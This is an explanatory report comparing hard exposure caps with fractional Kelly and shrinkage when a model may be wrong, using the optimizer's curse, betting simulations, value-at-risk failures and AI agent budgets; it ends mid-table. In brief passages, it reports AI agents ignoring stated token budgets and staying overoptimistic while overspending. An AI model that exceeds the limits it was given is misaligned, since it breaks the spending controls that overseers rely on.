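# Hard exposure caps versus tuned optimization when an agent's model may be wrong

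## Choosing how much to stake on a model that may be wrong

A hard exposure cap is a fixed limit on how much of a resource an agent may risk, or on how wide a range of actions it may take. Tuned optimization means following a model's recommendation after weakening it by an adjustable factor, penalty or margin. Both protect an agent from mistakes in its model of the world, and versions of both appear in gambling, fund management, bank regulation, control engineering and artificial intelligence (AI) safety research. They behave alike when the model is roughly right but can behave very differently when it is badly wrong.

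A model produces an estimate, such as the expected profit on each dollar invested, and a rule turns that estimate into an exposure, the amount at stake on one decision or over a period. The average result depends on the edge, the true expected gain per unit staked, which the agent cannot see beforehand. The model's figure for it is the estimated edge. The rule for sizing the stake determines how much a given error in that figure costs. Suppose an investor's model puts the edge at 10 cents per dollar when it is really minus 2 cents. If she stakes $1,000, she expects to gain $100 but loses $20 on average. If she stakes $100,000, the same error costs her $2,000 on average.

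### Ways for a model to be wrong

A model can have the right structure but a wrong parameter. If a bettor thinks a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time when the true figure is 52, more tosses will correct the estimate. A model can also leave out something that happens. If the bettor's model allows for winning and losing but not for a bookmaker who refuses to pay, the bettor can't learn of that risk from past tosses. Or the forecasts can be fine but the objective wrong, so that the agent achieves its objective and its designer does not want the result. Misspecification means that the true process or the true objective lies outside what the model allows for.

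Decision theory has mostly dealt with less serious problems than having no correct model, and formal treatments often assume that one of the agent's models is correct. In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020) call this assumption questionable. They distinguish risk, where the agent knows the probabilities, from ambiguity, where it does not know which of several models or parameters is right, and from misspecification, where it fears that none of its models is right. Since every model simplifies, they quote the statistician George Box, who wrote that "it is inappropriate to be concerned about mice when there are tigers abroad," meaning that large errors deserve attention before small ones.

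Overconfidence means stating a larger advantage, or narrower uncertainty, than the facts support. It is different from inaccuracy. A forecaster who gives a 50 percent chance of rain every day is not much use, but nobody will bet heavily on those forecasts. A forecaster who gives 95 percent on days when it rains 80 percent of the time knows far more about the weather, but is more dangerous to a bettor who sizes stakes by the stated figure. Greater ability does not reliably remove overconfidence. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five AI agents predict, at each step of a task, a lower and an upper bound on the budget they would still need. Skill at the tasks correlated only weakly with skill at predicting the budget (about 0.35, a rough figure with so few agents). The most capable models were consistently too optimistic and kept spending when success was unlikely.

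### The optimizer's curse

An agent can be overconfident even when each of its estimates is right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that an agent who always takes the option with the highest estimate should expect to receive less than that estimate. If ten options are all worth zero and the agent estimates each with a standard error of 1, the highest estimate will be 1.54 on average, but the agent will receive zero. With three options the gap is 0.85, and *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) quotes a textbook figure of about 2 for thirty. The gap keeps growing more slowly as options are added, reaching about 3.2 for a thousand.

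*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives the proof in a few lines. The agent chooses the option with the highest estimate, so that option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, while its true value is at most as high. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the truly best option's. Which option is truly best does not depend on the errors, so that option's overestimate averages zero. The chosen option's overestimate therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero whenever errors can change the choice.

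Real differences between the options weaken the effect, though by less than the original paper reported. With three options whose true values lie one standard error apart, the agent picks the right one 73 percent of the time. The 2006 paper put the average disappointment in this case at 0.22, but Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected a simulation error and raised it to 0.54. Errors that the estimates share also weaken the effect. If every plan for an oil field relies on the same guess about how much oil there is, a wrong guess raises or lowers all the estimates together, so picking the highest estimate does less to favor overestimated plans. A stake that depends on that guess will still be wrong.

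Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that an agent subject to the curse may be choosing as well as it can, and that the error lies in the value it then assigns to its choice. This error matters less if the agent only has to choose, but an agent that sizes its stake by the estimate will stake too much even on the right option. The choice itself can also be wrong when some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter on Muehlhauser's essay imagined ten boxes of coins, one labelled 50 with no error and nine with labels that could be off by as much as 19. The highest of those nine labels was 60, but all nine boxes held 45, so an agent that picked the highest label would get less than if it had picked the box labelled 50.

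Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior, a view of what such options are usually worth, before comparing the options. If true values vary around zero with variance τ² and estimation errors have variance σ², both normally distributed, the agent should multiply each estimate by τ²/(τ² + σ²). If the variances are equal, this halves each estimate. Statisticians call this shrinkage, and it removes the average disappointment if the prior is correct. Ben-Haim asks in his notes where such priors come from. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) add that the correction can be trusted only if the truth is among the possibilities the agent considers. They also treat the optimizer's curse as one form of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once somebody optimizes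 it. A more worrying form appears when hard optimization pushes the agent outside the range where the measure tracked the goal.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example of how badly a decision based on a wrong model can turn out, even with unlimited data and no noise. An agent chooses a dose between 0 and 1. The true benefit rises in a straight line to a peak just before 1, then drops to zero at 1. The agent models it with a straight line through the origin. If the peak is a benefit of 100 at a dose of 0.99, the fitted line has a root mean square error below 6, an excellent fit by most standards. But the line keeps rising all the way to 1, so the agent picks a dose of 1, expects a benefit of 99.5 and gets nothing. A dose of 0.5 would have brought about 50. Refitting the line on fresh data would not help, because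 the error comes from the shape of the model.

Bastani and colleagues concede that the benefit in that example collapses implausibly fast, so they also simulated a more realistic case, the assignment of refugees to cities. They built the simulation so that no assignment could beat a random one. A standard method of estimating the gain from the fitted model still gave an estimate of about 60 percent more employment. Published studies of real refugee matching had reported gains of 22 to 75 percent. Those gains may still be real, and one of the original teams has since established gains by a method that does not rely on the fitted model. But of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from optimizing on an estimated model, 53 also used a model to measure those gains.

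AI systems that plan with a learned simulation of their surroundings face the same problem. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that such planning can favour actions whose results the simulation predicts too optimistically. In its example, a robot's simulation has lost track of a hidden obstacle, so the path through the obstacle looks clear and the planner may well choose it. Good average prediction is no evidence of safety here, because the actions the planner picks are not typical.

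### One curve flattens, the other keeps rising

Let r be the exposure that the model recommends. In betting, r might be the Kelly stake, the share of wealth that maximizes long-run growth if the model's probabilities are right. A hard cap replaces r with min(r, L), so the agent follows the recommendation only up to a limit L. For the cap to be hard, L must not depend on the agent's own model, and the agent must not be able to trade the limit away for expected gain. Whoever chooses L may well use a model to do it, but L must not change when the agent's estimates change. The simplest form of tuned optimization is the scaled rule c × r, with c between 0 and 1.

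With a cap at 10 percent of wealth and a scaling factor of one half, the two rules give these exposures:

| Model's recommendation | Hard cap, L = 10% | Scaled rule, c = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 2% |
| 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 60% | 10% | 30% |
| 100% | 10% | 50% |

The capped rule follows the model's recommendation in full up to the limit L and stakes L on anything larger. The scaled rule stakes half of every recommendation. Scaling is therefore more cautious than the cap when the recommendation is below L/c, here 20 percent of wealth, and less cautious when it is above. If a model wrongly recommends 8 percent of wealth on one bet after another, the cap never applies and the agent bears the errors in full, whereas scaling would have halved every stake.

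A cap limits how much the agent stakes when selection inflates its estimates. In the example of the ten worthless options, suppose the agent's model recommends staking 10 percent of wealth for each unit of estimated value. Selection alone then produces an average recommendation of about 15 percent, and the scaled rule stakes half of that, under 8 percent. If the agent searches through a thousand worthless options, the average recommendation rises to about 32 percent and the scaled stake to about 16 percent. The capped stake never exceeds 10 percent, however many options the agent searches. If the agent cannot lose more than it stakes, the cap also limits its loss on that decision, with no assumption about probabilities. Some derivatives can lose many times the money put down, so for those L has to apply to the possible loss. The scaled rule has a maximum stake only if the recommendation has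 a maximum. For example, an agent that cannot borrow will never stake more than half its wealth under half scaling.

### What counts as a hard cap

A spending limit that a bank enforces on an agent's account is a hard cap, because the bank declines any payment that would breach it, whatever the agent believes about the purchase. If the agent is only told about a limit, it can still exceed it. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) had a mid-sized open language model repair faulty programs and counted the tokens it used, which are the units of text by which providers bill. With no budget, an average run used 10,088 tokens. With a stated but unenforced budget of 1,532, it used 9,281. When the software ended any run about to exceed 1,532, the average fell to about 600. Enforcement also reduced the share of programs repaired from 73.5 to 53.5 percent.

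Where the limit is enforced also matters. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of AI agents overrunning their budgets, including loops of retries that cost a few cents each but can add up to thousands of dollars. A counter in the agent's own program can reserve the estimated cost of each call in advance, but the estimate fails for models that bill for hidden reasoning beyond the stated output limit. Sub-agents sharing a budget can also overspend if each checks the balance before the others have paid. In Khan's test, a counter that allowed this overshot the budget in all 30 runs, while one that made the sub-agents take turns never did.

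Value-at-risk limits are usually not hard caps. Value-at-risk is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with some small probability, such as 5 percent. An explainer from King's College London gives the example of a position with a 1 percent chance of losing $100 million, which can have a 5 percent value-at-risk of zero because the measure ignores the worst 5 percent of outcomes. Value-at-risk also depends on a model. In the simulated market of *Regulatory Medicine Against Financial Market Instability* (2010), traders face a limit on borrowing and, in one version, a value-at-risk limit that each trader calculates individually. The value-at-risk limit does cap a trader's demand, but the cap equals the trader's wealth divided by the estimated risk per dollar held, so halving the risk estimate doubles the cap.

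JPMorgan Chase did much the same in January 2012. The US Senate's *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) recounts that the bank's Chief Investment Office was in breach of its value-at-risk limit when it hurriedly adopted a new model of its own. Measured risk immediately fell by 50 percent, which ended the breach, and the office took on riskier trades. Its portfolio of credit derivatives tripled in nominal size over the quarter, to $157 billion, and lost at least $6.2 billion by the end of the year. Weak enforcement also contributed. The office breached its various risk limits more than 330 times in four months, and managers mostly ignored the breaches or raised the limit, so they might have treated a fixed limit the same way. The office had no limits on the size of a position, though the bank's investment arm commonly used them for the same instruments.

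A model-based limit can allow too much risk even if nobody cheats. Ju and Pearson (1998), in *Using Value-at-Risk to Control Risk Taking*, found that a trader who knows where the risk estimates are wrong can take more risk than the limit permits. A trader who doesn't know about the errors and simply optimizes on the same estimates also ends up with understated risk, so the optimizer's curse affects the limit itself. A cap set as a share of wealth has a similar weakness if the agent estimates the value of its own wealth. The JPMorgan traders priced their holdings favourably enough to report about $500 million less in losses than midpoint market prices would have shown.

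A budget that holds only on average is not a hard cap, because an agent held to an average of $10 a day can spend nothing for 99 days and $1,000 on the hundredth. A limit on total spending would be a hard cap for the whole period, but it would still allow the agent to spend $1,000 in one day. A modest goal is not a hard cap either. The goal "make 100 paperclips" limits what the agent wants, but the agent can still use any amount of steel and electricity to become more certain that it has made them.

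A limit is hard only if it restricts the resource itself and the agent's estimates cannot change it. Even then, it does not protect against small errors, and it restricts a good model as much as a bad one. Scaling reduces every stake, most of all where the model is most confident, but exposure still grows with confidence. Which errors does each approach protect against, and how much gain does it give up when the model is right?

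## Kelly betting, fractional Kelly and a fixed limit on the stake

Repeated betting is the simplest setting in which to answer both questions, because we can calculate the loss from a wrong stake exactly. Suppose a bettor can repeatedly stake any share of her wealth on a coin that lands heads with probability p, a little above one half. She gains the amount of her stake on heads and loses it on tails. Staking everything every time maximizes her expected wealth, since each dollar staked gains on average, but a single tail then ruins her. If p is 53 percent, her chance of surviving ten such bets is about 1 in 570. If she stakes as little as possible, she is safe but gains almost nothing.

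John Kelly proposed a compromise in 1956, which is to maximize the expected logarithm of wealth. The mathematician Edward Thorp used it to size his bets when he counted cards at blackjack, and later in the stock market. Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, sets out the derivation. If the bettor always stakes the same share f of her current wealth, a win multiplies her wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Logarithms turn this chain of multiplications into a sum, and over many bets the share of wins settles at p. The logarithm of her wealth therefore grows per bet by

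g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

The slope of this curve is p/(1 + f) − (1 − p)/(1 − f). It falls steadily as f rises and reaches zero at f = 2p − 1, which is the Kelly stake. For the 53 percent coin, the Kelly stake is 6 percent of wealth. Log growth is then 0.18 percent per bet, enough to double her wealth about every 385 bets. If a winning bet pays b times the stake, the Kelly stake is the edge divided by b, so for a given edge it is smaller on long shots. With a 14 percent edge, the Kelly stake is 14 percent of wealth at even money but only 2.8 percent at odds of 5 to 1.

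Most investments have more than two outcomes, so a more general formula is useful. For small x, ln(1 + x) is close to x − x²/2. Busseti, Ryu and Boyd (2016), in *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling*, use this approximation to connect Kelly betting with ordinary portfolio theory. If a unit staked earns μ on average with variance σ², growth is roughly

g(f) ≈ μf − σ²f²/2.

The curve peaks at f = μ/σ², the edge divided by the variance. (Strictly, σ² is the average squared profit, which nearly equals the variance when the edge is small.) An asset that earns 5 percent a year more than cash, with a standard deviation of 20 percent, has a Kelly stake of 0.05/0.04, or 125 percent of wealth, so the investor would have to borrow to reach it.

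The approximate growth curve is a parabola that starts at zero, peaks at the Kelly stake and returns to zero at twice the Kelly stake. Beyond that point, even a bettor with an advantage on every bet will almost surely see her wealth shrink towards nothing. For the 53 percent coin, Thorp puts the exact crossing at about 11.97 percent of wealth, just under twice the Kelly stake of 6 percent. Miller (2025), in *The Kelly Criterion and Utility Function Optimisation for Stochastic Binary Games*, also derives the factor of two, but adds a small correction that puts the crossing above double. His correction omits a larger term of the opposite sign, so the true crossing is slightly below double. The gap widens as the edge grows. For a 60 percent coin, the Kelly stake is 20 percent and the crossing is at about 39 percent.

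### Reasons for staking less

Most bettors use fractional Kelly, which means staking a fixed share c of the full Kelly stake, such as a half or a quarter. On the approximate curve, half Kelly gives 75 percent of the maximum growth rate and quarter Kelly gives 44 percent.

In return the bettor gets smaller swings. *Why fractional Kelly?* (2023), a set of online simulations, mentions the well-known result that, over a long series of bets, a full Kelly bettor's wealth has a probability x of falling to a share x of its starting value at some point. She therefore has a 50 percent chance of losing half her starting money at some point. If she bets a fraction c of the Kelly stake, and the bets are small, the probability is x raised to the power 2/c − 1. Half Kelly reduces the chance of losing half to 12.5 percent, and quarter Kelly to 0.8 percent.

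Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, reports a simulation in which the bettor knows her edge exactly. She starts with 1,000 and makes 700 bets, each with a 14 percent edge, at odds from even money to 5 to 1. In 1,000 runs, the median final wealth was 17,269 with full Kelly and 8,043 with half Kelly. But 84 of the full Kelly runs ended with 500 or less, compared with 10 of the half Kelly runs. The worst full Kelly run lost 98 percent through bad luck alone and ended with 18.

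The economist Paul Samuelson objected that Kelly's rule is best only for someone who values wealth by its logarithm, and Ziemba agrees. A more cautious investor should stake less even with a perfect model. If returns follow a lognormal distribution, half Kelly is exactly optimal for someone who values wealth w at −1/w. A fraction chosen to suit the investor's caution makes no allowance for errors in the model, so an investor who would stake half Kelly with a perfect model should stake less if she doubts her edge.

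Doubt about the probabilities is a separate reason. Suppose the bettor's estimate of the Kelly stake is right on average but has some random error. Growth falls with the square of the distance between her stake and the right one, so she loses growth whether the error is up or down. Scaling shrinks the error along with the stake. The best compromise is to multiply the estimated stake by 1 − 1/(1 + S²), where S is the edge divided by the standard error of its estimate. *Never Go Full Kelly*, an online essay, takes this rule from the statisticians Baker and McHale. If the edge equals its standard error, the rule gives half Kelly; if it is twice as large, 80 percent. The rule works only if the standard error is honest. An overconfident model reports too small an error, and the rule then moves the bettor closer to the full stake. (A Bayesian would correct the probability itself before computing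 the stake.)

Random variation in the true chances matters much less. In the simulation in *Why fractional Kelly?*, the bettor assumes a 70 percent chance of winning every bet, while the true chance varies around 70 percent from bet to bet. The best stake fell from 40 percent of wealth to 38 percent when the standard deviation was 5 percentage points, and to 36 percent when it was 20 points. The formula for g(f) leads us to expect little change, because growth depends only on the average chance. According to the same page, Thorp thinks the better argument for half Kelly is that people generally overestimate their chance of winning.

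A bettor may also think that the market knows something she does not. Suppose a contract costs m and pays $1 if an event happens. If she believes the event has probability p, the Kelly stake is (p − m)/(1 − m) of her wealth. If she instead averages her probability with the market price, giving her own a weight of c, the gap between her probability and the price shrinks to c(p − m), and her stake shrinks to c times the original. Before the 2020 US presidential election, betting markets gave Joe Biden about a 60 percent chance of winning, and the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight gave him about 90 percent. A full Kelly bettor who trusted the site's forecast would have staked 75 percent of her wealth. With equal weight on both, the probability becomes 75 percent and the stake 37.5 percent. As a commenter on *Never Go Full Kelly* pointed out, betting this smaller fraction is the same as betting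 full Kelly on a revised probability.

### How much overstatement a fraction can absorb

Let the model overstate the edge k times while getting the variance right. It then recommends k times the true Kelly stake, and an agent using the fraction c stakes ck times the true Kelly stake. Putting this into the approximate growth curve and dividing by the best possible growth gives

relative growth = 2ck − (ck)².

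| Overstatement k | Full Kelly | Half Kelly | Quarter Kelly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 75% | 44% |
| 2 | 0% | 100% | 75% |
| 4 | −800% | 0% | 100% |
| 8 | −4,800% | −800% | 0% |

Only the product ck matters, where c is the fraction of the Kelly stake that the agent bets and k is the ratio of the model's estimated edge to the true edge. Half Kelly maximizes growth when the model doubles the edge and breaks even when the model quadruples it. Growth turns negative once ck exceeds 2, so an agent betting any fraction c will lose wealth over time if its model overstates the edge by a factor of more than 2/c. A larger ck also weakens protection against large falls, since the chance of ever falling to a share x of starting wealth is x^(2/(ck) − 1). If the model doubles the edge, half Kelly has a 50 percent chance of losing half the starting wealth at some point, the same as full Kelly with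 a correct model. At ck = 2, that loss is certain to happen eventually.

With a fixed cap L, by contrast, overstating the edge can't make growth negative as long as there is a true edge and L is less than twice the true Kelly stake, because every stake the agent can place is then small enough for wealth to grow. The person who sets L doesn't need to know how wrong the model might be, but does need a rough lower bound on the true edge. With even-money bets on a coin landing heads, a cap of 5 percent is safe in this sense only if the coin lands heads more than about 51.25 percent of the time.

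The difference is smaller if the agent cannot borrow, because scaled stakes then also have a maximum. When the model is extremely overconfident, quarter Kelly amounts to a loose cap of 25 percent, which keeps growth positive if the true probability is above about 56 percent.

### Three bets with a 5 percent cap

The figures below are the exact log growth per even-money bet under full Kelly, quarter Kelly and a cap of 5 percent of wealth. The capped agent stakes the full Kelly amount, up to the cap.

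| Model's probability | True probability | 5% cap | Quarter Kelly | Full Kelly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 55% | +0.38% | −0.01% | −40% |
| 90% | 90% | +3.9% | +14.2% | +36.8% |
| 52% | 48% | −0.24% | −0.045% | −0.24% |

In the first bet, the model recommends staking 80 percent of wealth, eight times the right stake of 10 percent. Full Kelly follows that recommendation and loses about a third of the bettor's wealth per bet. The approximate formula would give −24 percent, because it understates the damage from very large stakes. Quarter Kelly stakes 20 percent, which is almost exactly where growth returns to zero. The 5 percent cap keeps three quarters of the best possible growth of 0.50 percent, but this is because 5 percent happens to suit this bet, and a cap of 25 percent would have lost money.

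The model again gives a probability of 90 percent, so the agent cannot tell the second bet from the first, but this time the model is right. After 50 bets, typical wealth is about 7 times its starting value under the cap and about 1,200 times under quarter Kelly. Compared with quarter Kelly, the cap adds 0.39 points of growth per bet when the model is wrong and loses 10.3 points when it is right. An agent who cares only about growth should therefore prefer quarter Kelly unless more than 96 percent of the model's 90 percent forecasts are as bad as the first one.

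In the third bet the model recommends a stake of 4 percent, so the cap never applies. The coin favors the other side, so any stake loses money on average. After 1,000 bets the capped agent typically has 9 percent of her wealth left, and the quarter Kelly agent has 64 percent. Scaling slows the loss to about a fifth of the speed. A cap would have to be as low as 1 percent to do the same.

Grant and Johnstone simulated something close to this third bet in *Underbetting the Market*. Their investor believes a coin has a 60 percent chance of winning when the true chance is 52.5 percent, and any money she does not stake earns 5 percent per round in safe bonds. At the true chance, the coin pays no more on average than the bonds, so the right stake is zero. Her wealth grew by a typical factor of 1.038 per round under full Kelly and 1.049 under 30 percent Kelly, compared with 1.05 for holding only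 bonds. After 30 rounds, she had less than she started with in 11.8 percent of runs under full Kelly and in none under 30 percent Kelly.

A tenth of Kelly would have beaten the cap in all three bets, with growth of about 0.48, 6.1 and −0.02 percent. The case for the cap rests on bets that aren't in the table, where the edge is small and the model is right. If the model correctly gives a coin a 52 percent chance of heads, the capped agent stakes the full Kelly amount, 4 percent, and gets the best possible growth, 0.080 percent per bet. Quarter Kelly gets 0.035 percent and a tenth of Kelly gets 0.015 percent. A fraction small enough to protect against a badly wrong forecast gives up most of the growth available when the forecast is right.

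### Outcomes that the sample does not contain

A model that omits a possible outcome can do more damage than one that only gets the probabilities wrong. In *Kelly Betting Can Be Too Conservative*, Hsieh, Barmish and Gubner (2017) study a bet that nearly always earns 1 unit for each unit staked, but has a small probability ε of losing a much larger amount. If that loss is 100 units per unit staked, the Kelly stake is (1 − 101ε)/100 of wealth. This is below 1 percent however small ε is, because a 1 percent stake could lose everything.

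Suppose the bettor knows none of this and relies on 50 past results. If ε is 1 in 1,000, there is a 95 percent chance that all 50 are gains. From that sample, she would conclude that the bet cannot lose and that the Kelly stake is all her wealth. The first loss would then cost her a hundred times what she owns. The chance of at least one loss in 1,000 rounds is 63 percent.

Hsieh and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion. They think the theoretical stake is wrong because it rules out excellent bets on account of events that will probably never occur. More generally, they prove that if the worst possible result is a loss of x per unit staked, the Kelly stake can be at most 1/x of wealth. A normal distribution has no worst result, so a bettor who takes it literally should never bet, even when the average gain is far larger than the standard deviation. Kelly stakes computed from a million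 draws look more sensible. With a standard deviation of 1, they were about 20 percent of wealth for an average gain of 1 and about 90 percent for an average gain of 4.

They are right that the rule is extreme. Under logarithmic utility, ruin is infinitely bad, so the worst outcome in the model limits the stake whether its probability is 1 in 100 or 1 in a billion. Someone who bets only once, and whose creditors can take only what she has, might reasonably stake more. But their argument is much weaker for an agent who bets repeatedly, because small chances of ruin add up.

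The limit of 1/x acts as a cap, but it comes from the model and disappears when the bad outcome is missing from the data. Scaling down the stake does not restore it. In the example with x = 100, half Kelly on the sample would stake half the bettor's wealth and could lose 50 times her wealth. A 5 percent cap works only if it applies to the possible loss. It then limits her stake to 0.05 percent of her wealth, which still grows by about 0.045 percent per bet when ε is 1 in 1,000. To apply the cap, she has to know that the position can lose 100 times the stake, which she can often learn from the terms of a contract but not from 50 good results.

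Less dramatic omissions also matter. *Why fractional Kelly?* considers a stock priced at 100 that has a 60 percent chance of rising to 125 and a 40 percent chance of falling to 75. The Kelly stake is 80 percent of wealth. Adding a 1 percent chance that the stock becomes worthless cuts the best stake to about half of wealth, and a 2 percent chance cuts it below 40 percent. An investor who overlooked the 2 percent chance and staked 80 percent would lose money in the long run, while one who staked half as much would still make some. Fractional Kelly is enough protection in this case because the investor can lose no more than the stake if the omitted outcome occurs.

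### Limiting drawdowns with the same model

Some bettors prefer to choose the risk they will accept and calculate the stake from it. Busseti and colleagues maximize growth subject to a limit on drawdown, the fall in wealth below its starting value. For example, bettors may require that the chance of ever losing more than 30 percent of their starting wealth stay below 10 percent. That condition is hard to compute, so Busseti and colleagues replace it with a stricter one that a standard optimizer can handle. If R is the factor by which one round of betting multiplies wealth, the average of R to the power −λ must not exceed 1, where λ in this example is ln(0.1)/ln(0.7), or about 6.46.

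They tested the method on 19 simultaneous bets with 100 possible joint outcomes. Under full Kelly, wealth grew by 6.2 percent per round but fell more than 30 percent below its starting level in 40 percent of simulations. Under the constrained bets, it grew by 4.3 percent and fell that far in 7 percent of simulations. When they relaxed λ until the chance of such a fall was almost exactly 10 percent, growth rose to 4.7 percent. Fractional Kelly with the same risk produced growth of only about 3.5 percent, because it shrinks every bet by the same proportion, while the constrained method also spreads money across more bets. In a second test, with returns more like those of a stock portfolio, fractional Kelly did essentially as well.

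In both tests, the outcomes came from the same distribution that the optimizer had used, and the guarantee holds only if that distribution is right. For the first of the three coins above, the model probability is 90 percent and the true probability is 55 percent. Under the model, the constraint allows a stake of about 28 percent of wealth, which is more than quarter Kelly. At that stake the bettor actually loses about 1.1 percent per bet, so her wealth is certain to fall by more than 30 percent eventually, although the constraint was meant to limit the chance of such a fall to 10 percent.

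### Betting experiments in three sports

The fullest practical comparison comes from Uhrín, Šourek and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice*. They used real odds and statistical forecasts for 2,700 Korean horse races, 16,000 American professional basketball games and 32,000 soccer matches. Each forecast was for a race or game that the forecasting model had not yet been trained on. They split each dataset in two, tuned each strategy's settings on one part and tested it on the other. They ran each strategy 1,000 times, each time shuffling the races or games and leaving out a tenth of them. They counted a run as ruined if wealth ever fell below 0.01 percent of the starting amount.

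The table gives median final wealth for a starting wealth of 1.

| Strategy | Horse racing | Basketball | Soccer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Kelly | 4.11 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| Fractional Kelly | 3.39 | 2.40 | 10.05 |
| Fractional Kelly with a maximum bet | 3.49 | 2.30 | 10.03 |
| Kelly with a drawdown limit | 3.30 | 2.21 | 10.25 |
| Kelly against the worst nearby probabilities | 2.97 | 1.39 | 6.20 |

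In horse racing, the model's forecasts were slightly more accurate than the odds, and full Kelly had the highest median, with ruin in 0.6 percent of runs. In the other two sports, the bookmaker was more accurate than the model. In basketball, for example, the bookmaker picked the winner in 70 percent of games and the model in 68 percent. Full Kelly led to ruin in every run of both sports, but betting a tuned fraction of the Kelly stake made money on the same forecasts.

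Hubáček and Šír (2020), in *Beating the market with a bad predictive model*, explain that a bettor can profit from a model worse than the bookmaker's if her errors differ enough from the bookmaker's, because the bookmaker has to price every game and she can choose which prices to accept. Uhrín and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands tails 40 percent of the time. The bookmaker estimates 35 percent and the bettor 45, so they are equally far off. At the bookmaker's odds, a bet on tails has a true edge of 8.4 percent, but the bettor puts it at 22 percent, about 2.6 times too high. If she bets full Kelly on her own estimate, she stakes 13 percent of her wealth instead of the correct 5 percent and loses about 0.3 percent per bet, even though the bet is favourable. With half Kelly, she gains about 0.2 percent per bet.

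Uhrín and colleagues conclude that fractional Kelly is the best choice for most purposes, provided that the bettor tunes the fraction to the uncertainty of the forecasts. The version that plans for the worst nearby probabilities grew most slowly but had the highest low point in every sport. The researchers call the evidence on a maximum bet inconclusive, since adding one raised the median slightly in horse racing and lowered it slightly in basketball. However, they did not compare a maximum bet directly with a fraction, because they tried the maximum bet only in combination with one. They also tuned both on games forecast by the same model, so the fraction had already corrected for most of the model's usual overconfidence, and the maximum bet had little left to correct in the test games.

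## How the model's errors decide between scaling and capping

If a bettor's model estimates a 20 percent edge on a bet, either the bet is that good or the estimate contains a large error. How much she should stake depends on which is more common, and that depends on how true edges and errors are distributed. Depending on the distributions, the best response to a large estimate may be to stake a fraction of the amount it implies, to stop at a fixed limit, or even to stake less as the estimate grows.

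Let x be the estimated edge, equal to the true edge plus an error. For a given stake, log growth is linear in the true edge, so the bettor can treat the posterior mean, the average true edge given x, as if it were the true edge. On an even-money bet, the Kelly stake equals the edge, so she should stake a share of her wealth equal to the posterior mean.

### Normal errors call for a fraction

Suppose the true edges of the bets she considers average zero, with variance s², and the errors average zero, with variance τ². If both are normal, Smith and Winkler's shrinkage formula gives a posterior mean of

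x · s²/(s² + τ²).

If both standard deviations are 2 percentage points, she should halve every estimate, which amounts to betting half Kelly on the raw one.

Li (2026), in *The Axiomatic Trader*, acknowledges that the formula is old and adds an upper bound on the fraction. A trading rule with more fitted parameters has larger errors. Let d be the effective number of parameters, n the number of non-overlapping observations, and ρ the highest per-period ratio of average return to standard deviation that the researcher thinks any rule could achieve. The best fraction of Kelly is at most 1/(1 + ϰ), where ϰ = d/(ρ²n). For example, with 4,000 daily observations and a ρ of 0.05, ρ²n is 10. The best fraction is then at most half Kelly for a rule with 10 fitted parameters and at most a quarter for one with 30. At ϰ = 1, full Kelly on the raw estimate has expected growth of at most zero.

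Li also warns against making the same correction twice. If a forecasting method has already shrunk an estimate from 4 percent to 2 percent, the bettor should stake the full 2 percent. Halving it again would give up a quarter of the available growth, although she might still do so out of caution.

### Exponential tails call for a cap

Normal distributions make very large deviations almost impossible. An estimate of 20 percent then most likely combines an edge of 10 points with an error of 10, because two deviations of 10 are far more probable than one of 20. If large errors are more common than a normal distribution implies, the error can account for most of the estimate.

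Suppose the errors follow a double-exponential distribution, in which the density of an error e is proportional to exp(−|e|/b). Each extra point of error is then rarer than the last by the same factor. To find the most probable true edge μ when x is positive, the bettor maximizes the log of its probability, which up to a constant is

−μ²/(2s²) − (x − μ)/b, for μ no larger than x.

Raising μ slightly costs μ/s² per unit in the first term and gains 1/b in the second. The gain is larger until μ reaches s²/b, so the most probable true edge is

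min(x, s²/b).

This is the formula for a hard cap of L = s²/b. If the edges and errors both have a standard deviation of 2 points, as before, b is 1.41 and the cap is 2.8 percent. The statistics are standard, but their application to stakes is original to this report.

However, the stake should follow the posterior mean, not the most probable edge. If the true edges are normal and the error distribution is smooth enough, integration by parts shows that the posterior mean is s² times the average downward slope of the errors' log density, taken over the errors that could have produced x. For normal errors, this slope keeps growing with the size of the error, so the mean keeps rising with x. For double-exponential errors, the slope is never more than 1/b, so the mean never exceeds s²/b. But the mean also shrinks small estimates, so at an estimate of 2 percent, the most probable edge is 2 percent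 while the mean is only 1.2 percent.

A mixture of the two shapes gives the combination that many practitioners use. The statistician Peter Huber asked in 1964 what to do if most errors are normal but a small share can have any symmetric distribution. The least favourable case for estimating an average turned out to be normal in the middle and exponential in the tails. If the change comes at k standard deviations, the most probable true edge is

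min(x · s²/(s² + τ²), k·s²/τ).

The bettor stakes a fraction of the estimate up to a point and a constant amount beyond it. With both standard deviations at 2 points and k at 1.5, which means just under 4 percent of errors are abnormal, she halves estimates up to 6 percent and stakes 3 percent on anything higher. The posterior mean stays close to the simple rule here.

The table gives the posterior mean, in percent, for five combinations, calculated for this report using Bayes' rule. In the first four columns of results, the true edges are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points. The Cauchy distribution has such heavy tails that it has no variance, and here half of its values lie within 2 points of zero.

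| Estimated edge | Normal errors | Double-exponential errors | Normal errors with exponential tails | Cauchy errors | Cauchy edges, normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
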